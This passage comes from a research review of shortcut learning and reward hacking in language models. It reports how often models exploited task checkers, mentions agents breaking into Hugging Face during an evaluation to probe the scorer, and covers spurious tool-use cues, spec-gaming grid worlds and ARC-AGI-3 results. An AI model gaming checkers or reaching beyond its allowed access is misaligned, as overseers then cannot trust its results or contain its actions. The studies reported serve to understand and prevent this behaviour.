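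When their reasoning was visible, the models gave a justification for 72 per cent of the exploits, often that the shortcut was efficient. These justifications may not reflect what produced the behaviour, but they do show that the model's reasoning included the information about the checker before it acted.

Earlier training may still have made such exploits more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 have the same architecture and pretraining, but R1-Zero was then trained by reinforcement learning, whereas Thaman describes V3's later training as mainly supervised, meaning it learned from example answers. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9 per cent of cases and V3 in 0.6 per cent. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

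The exact rate for V3 is also doubtful. Thaman reports 0.4 per cent for one family of tasks, but the paper describes ten versions of each of six steps, or 60 in all, so a single exploit would be 1.7 per cent. The large gap between the models is more believable than the exact rates.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce a high rate of exploits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman describes as trained partly by reinforcement learning, used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions, their rates were 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. Each increase is too small to be reliable on its own, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

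As in the games, designers could close many of the loopholes by changing the environment. Thaman restricted which files the models could read, protected the checking programs and made the checks stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed stayed about the same.

Confusion about the task can look like an understanding of the scorer. Çağatan and Zhao also tested several large models on the grid worlds without training them, and describe some of the results as specification gaming. But their prompts did not explain the goal or the rewards. GPT-5 mini stepped back and forth in the boat race, even after writing that it was doing so, but a model that couldn't identify the task might do the same. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. In another grid, a model got a high safety score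 because it misidentified a square that switched it off as an item to collect, and walked into it.

Exploiting loopholes can also depend on both training and a visible scorer. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and a co-author, 2026) describes models that learned in training to follow a visible incentive and returned to safe behaviour once it was hidden. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by the evaluation group METR.

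### Shortcuts in choosing a tool

Language models can also learn to rely on incidental cues, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code. In one experiment, every factual question, but no maths problem, began with the label "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]". The label had no bearing on whether a search was necessary, but in training it always appeared on the questions where searching helped.

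The researchers then put the label on new maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the model searched the web for 40.1 per cent of problems with the label and 0.9 per cent of the same problems without it. On harder problems the figures were 22.6 and 2.7 per cent. A model trained without the label searched at most 1.4 percentage points more often when the label was present.

In training, the model earned the same reward whether it learned to search when the question was factual or when the web label was present. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a useless search did not lower it if the model ignored the result. The web label hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K. But a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, reduced accuracy from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent in the model trained with that cue. A developer who looked only at accuracy might miss the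 first shortcut but would probably notice the second.

Knowledge from pretraining seems to influence which shortcuts a model learns. Marking the factual questions with a cue associated with programming, such as the header of a code notebook, increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Marking the maths problems in training with cues that suggested either code or the web did not produce a comparable habit of running Python on factual questions.

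Yang and colleagues attribute this second result to how much the model improved at each task. It got much better at the factual questions during training but hardly improved at maths, so it had not learned a new way of using Python that a cue could trigger. This is plausible, but they compared only two kinds of task, which differ in many other ways.

They also varied how reliably the formatting cue went with search in training. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model searched on maths problems with the cue than without it after training.

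| Cued training examples that went with search | Harder maths | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut almost disappeared somewhere between 80 and 70 per cent. Each row comes from one cue and one training run, so the threshold could easily differ elsewhere. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels made a clear difference, so there is no reason to expect a common threshold.

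Changing the reward removed the shortcut even though the cues stayed the same. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and every unnecessary call reduced the model's reward by 0.5. The extra searches fell to between 0 and 0.3 points for all three search cues, and the model stayed accurate on the maths problems. The designer had to know how to recognise an unnecessary search, but not which cue was misleading. The results with this reward cover only maths problems, where the model should never search, so they do not show whether it still searched when a factual question required it.

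### Unfamiliar games

The game-playing agents often lost their skill after a small change, and the evidence that language models share this weakness is mixed. One of the text grids has lava that moves between training and testing. The Qwen2.5 models did very badly on this grid before training. After GRPO training they did well, and their test scores stayed close to their training scores.

ARC-AGI-3 is a much broader test, in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A pretrained model trained with reinforcement learning can therefore still adapt broadly.

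The two tests are not quite the same, because nobody slightly altered a game that Astra had practised. Astra may also adapt in a way the Atari agents could not. A language model's weights stay fixed during a test, but the text it reads can include its earlier moves and their results. If it walked into the blocked passage in the nine-square maze, the collision would be recorded in that text, and it could try another route. The record of earlier moves may matter a great deal, because on the same day Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing this text.

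But OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show how much of this ability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.
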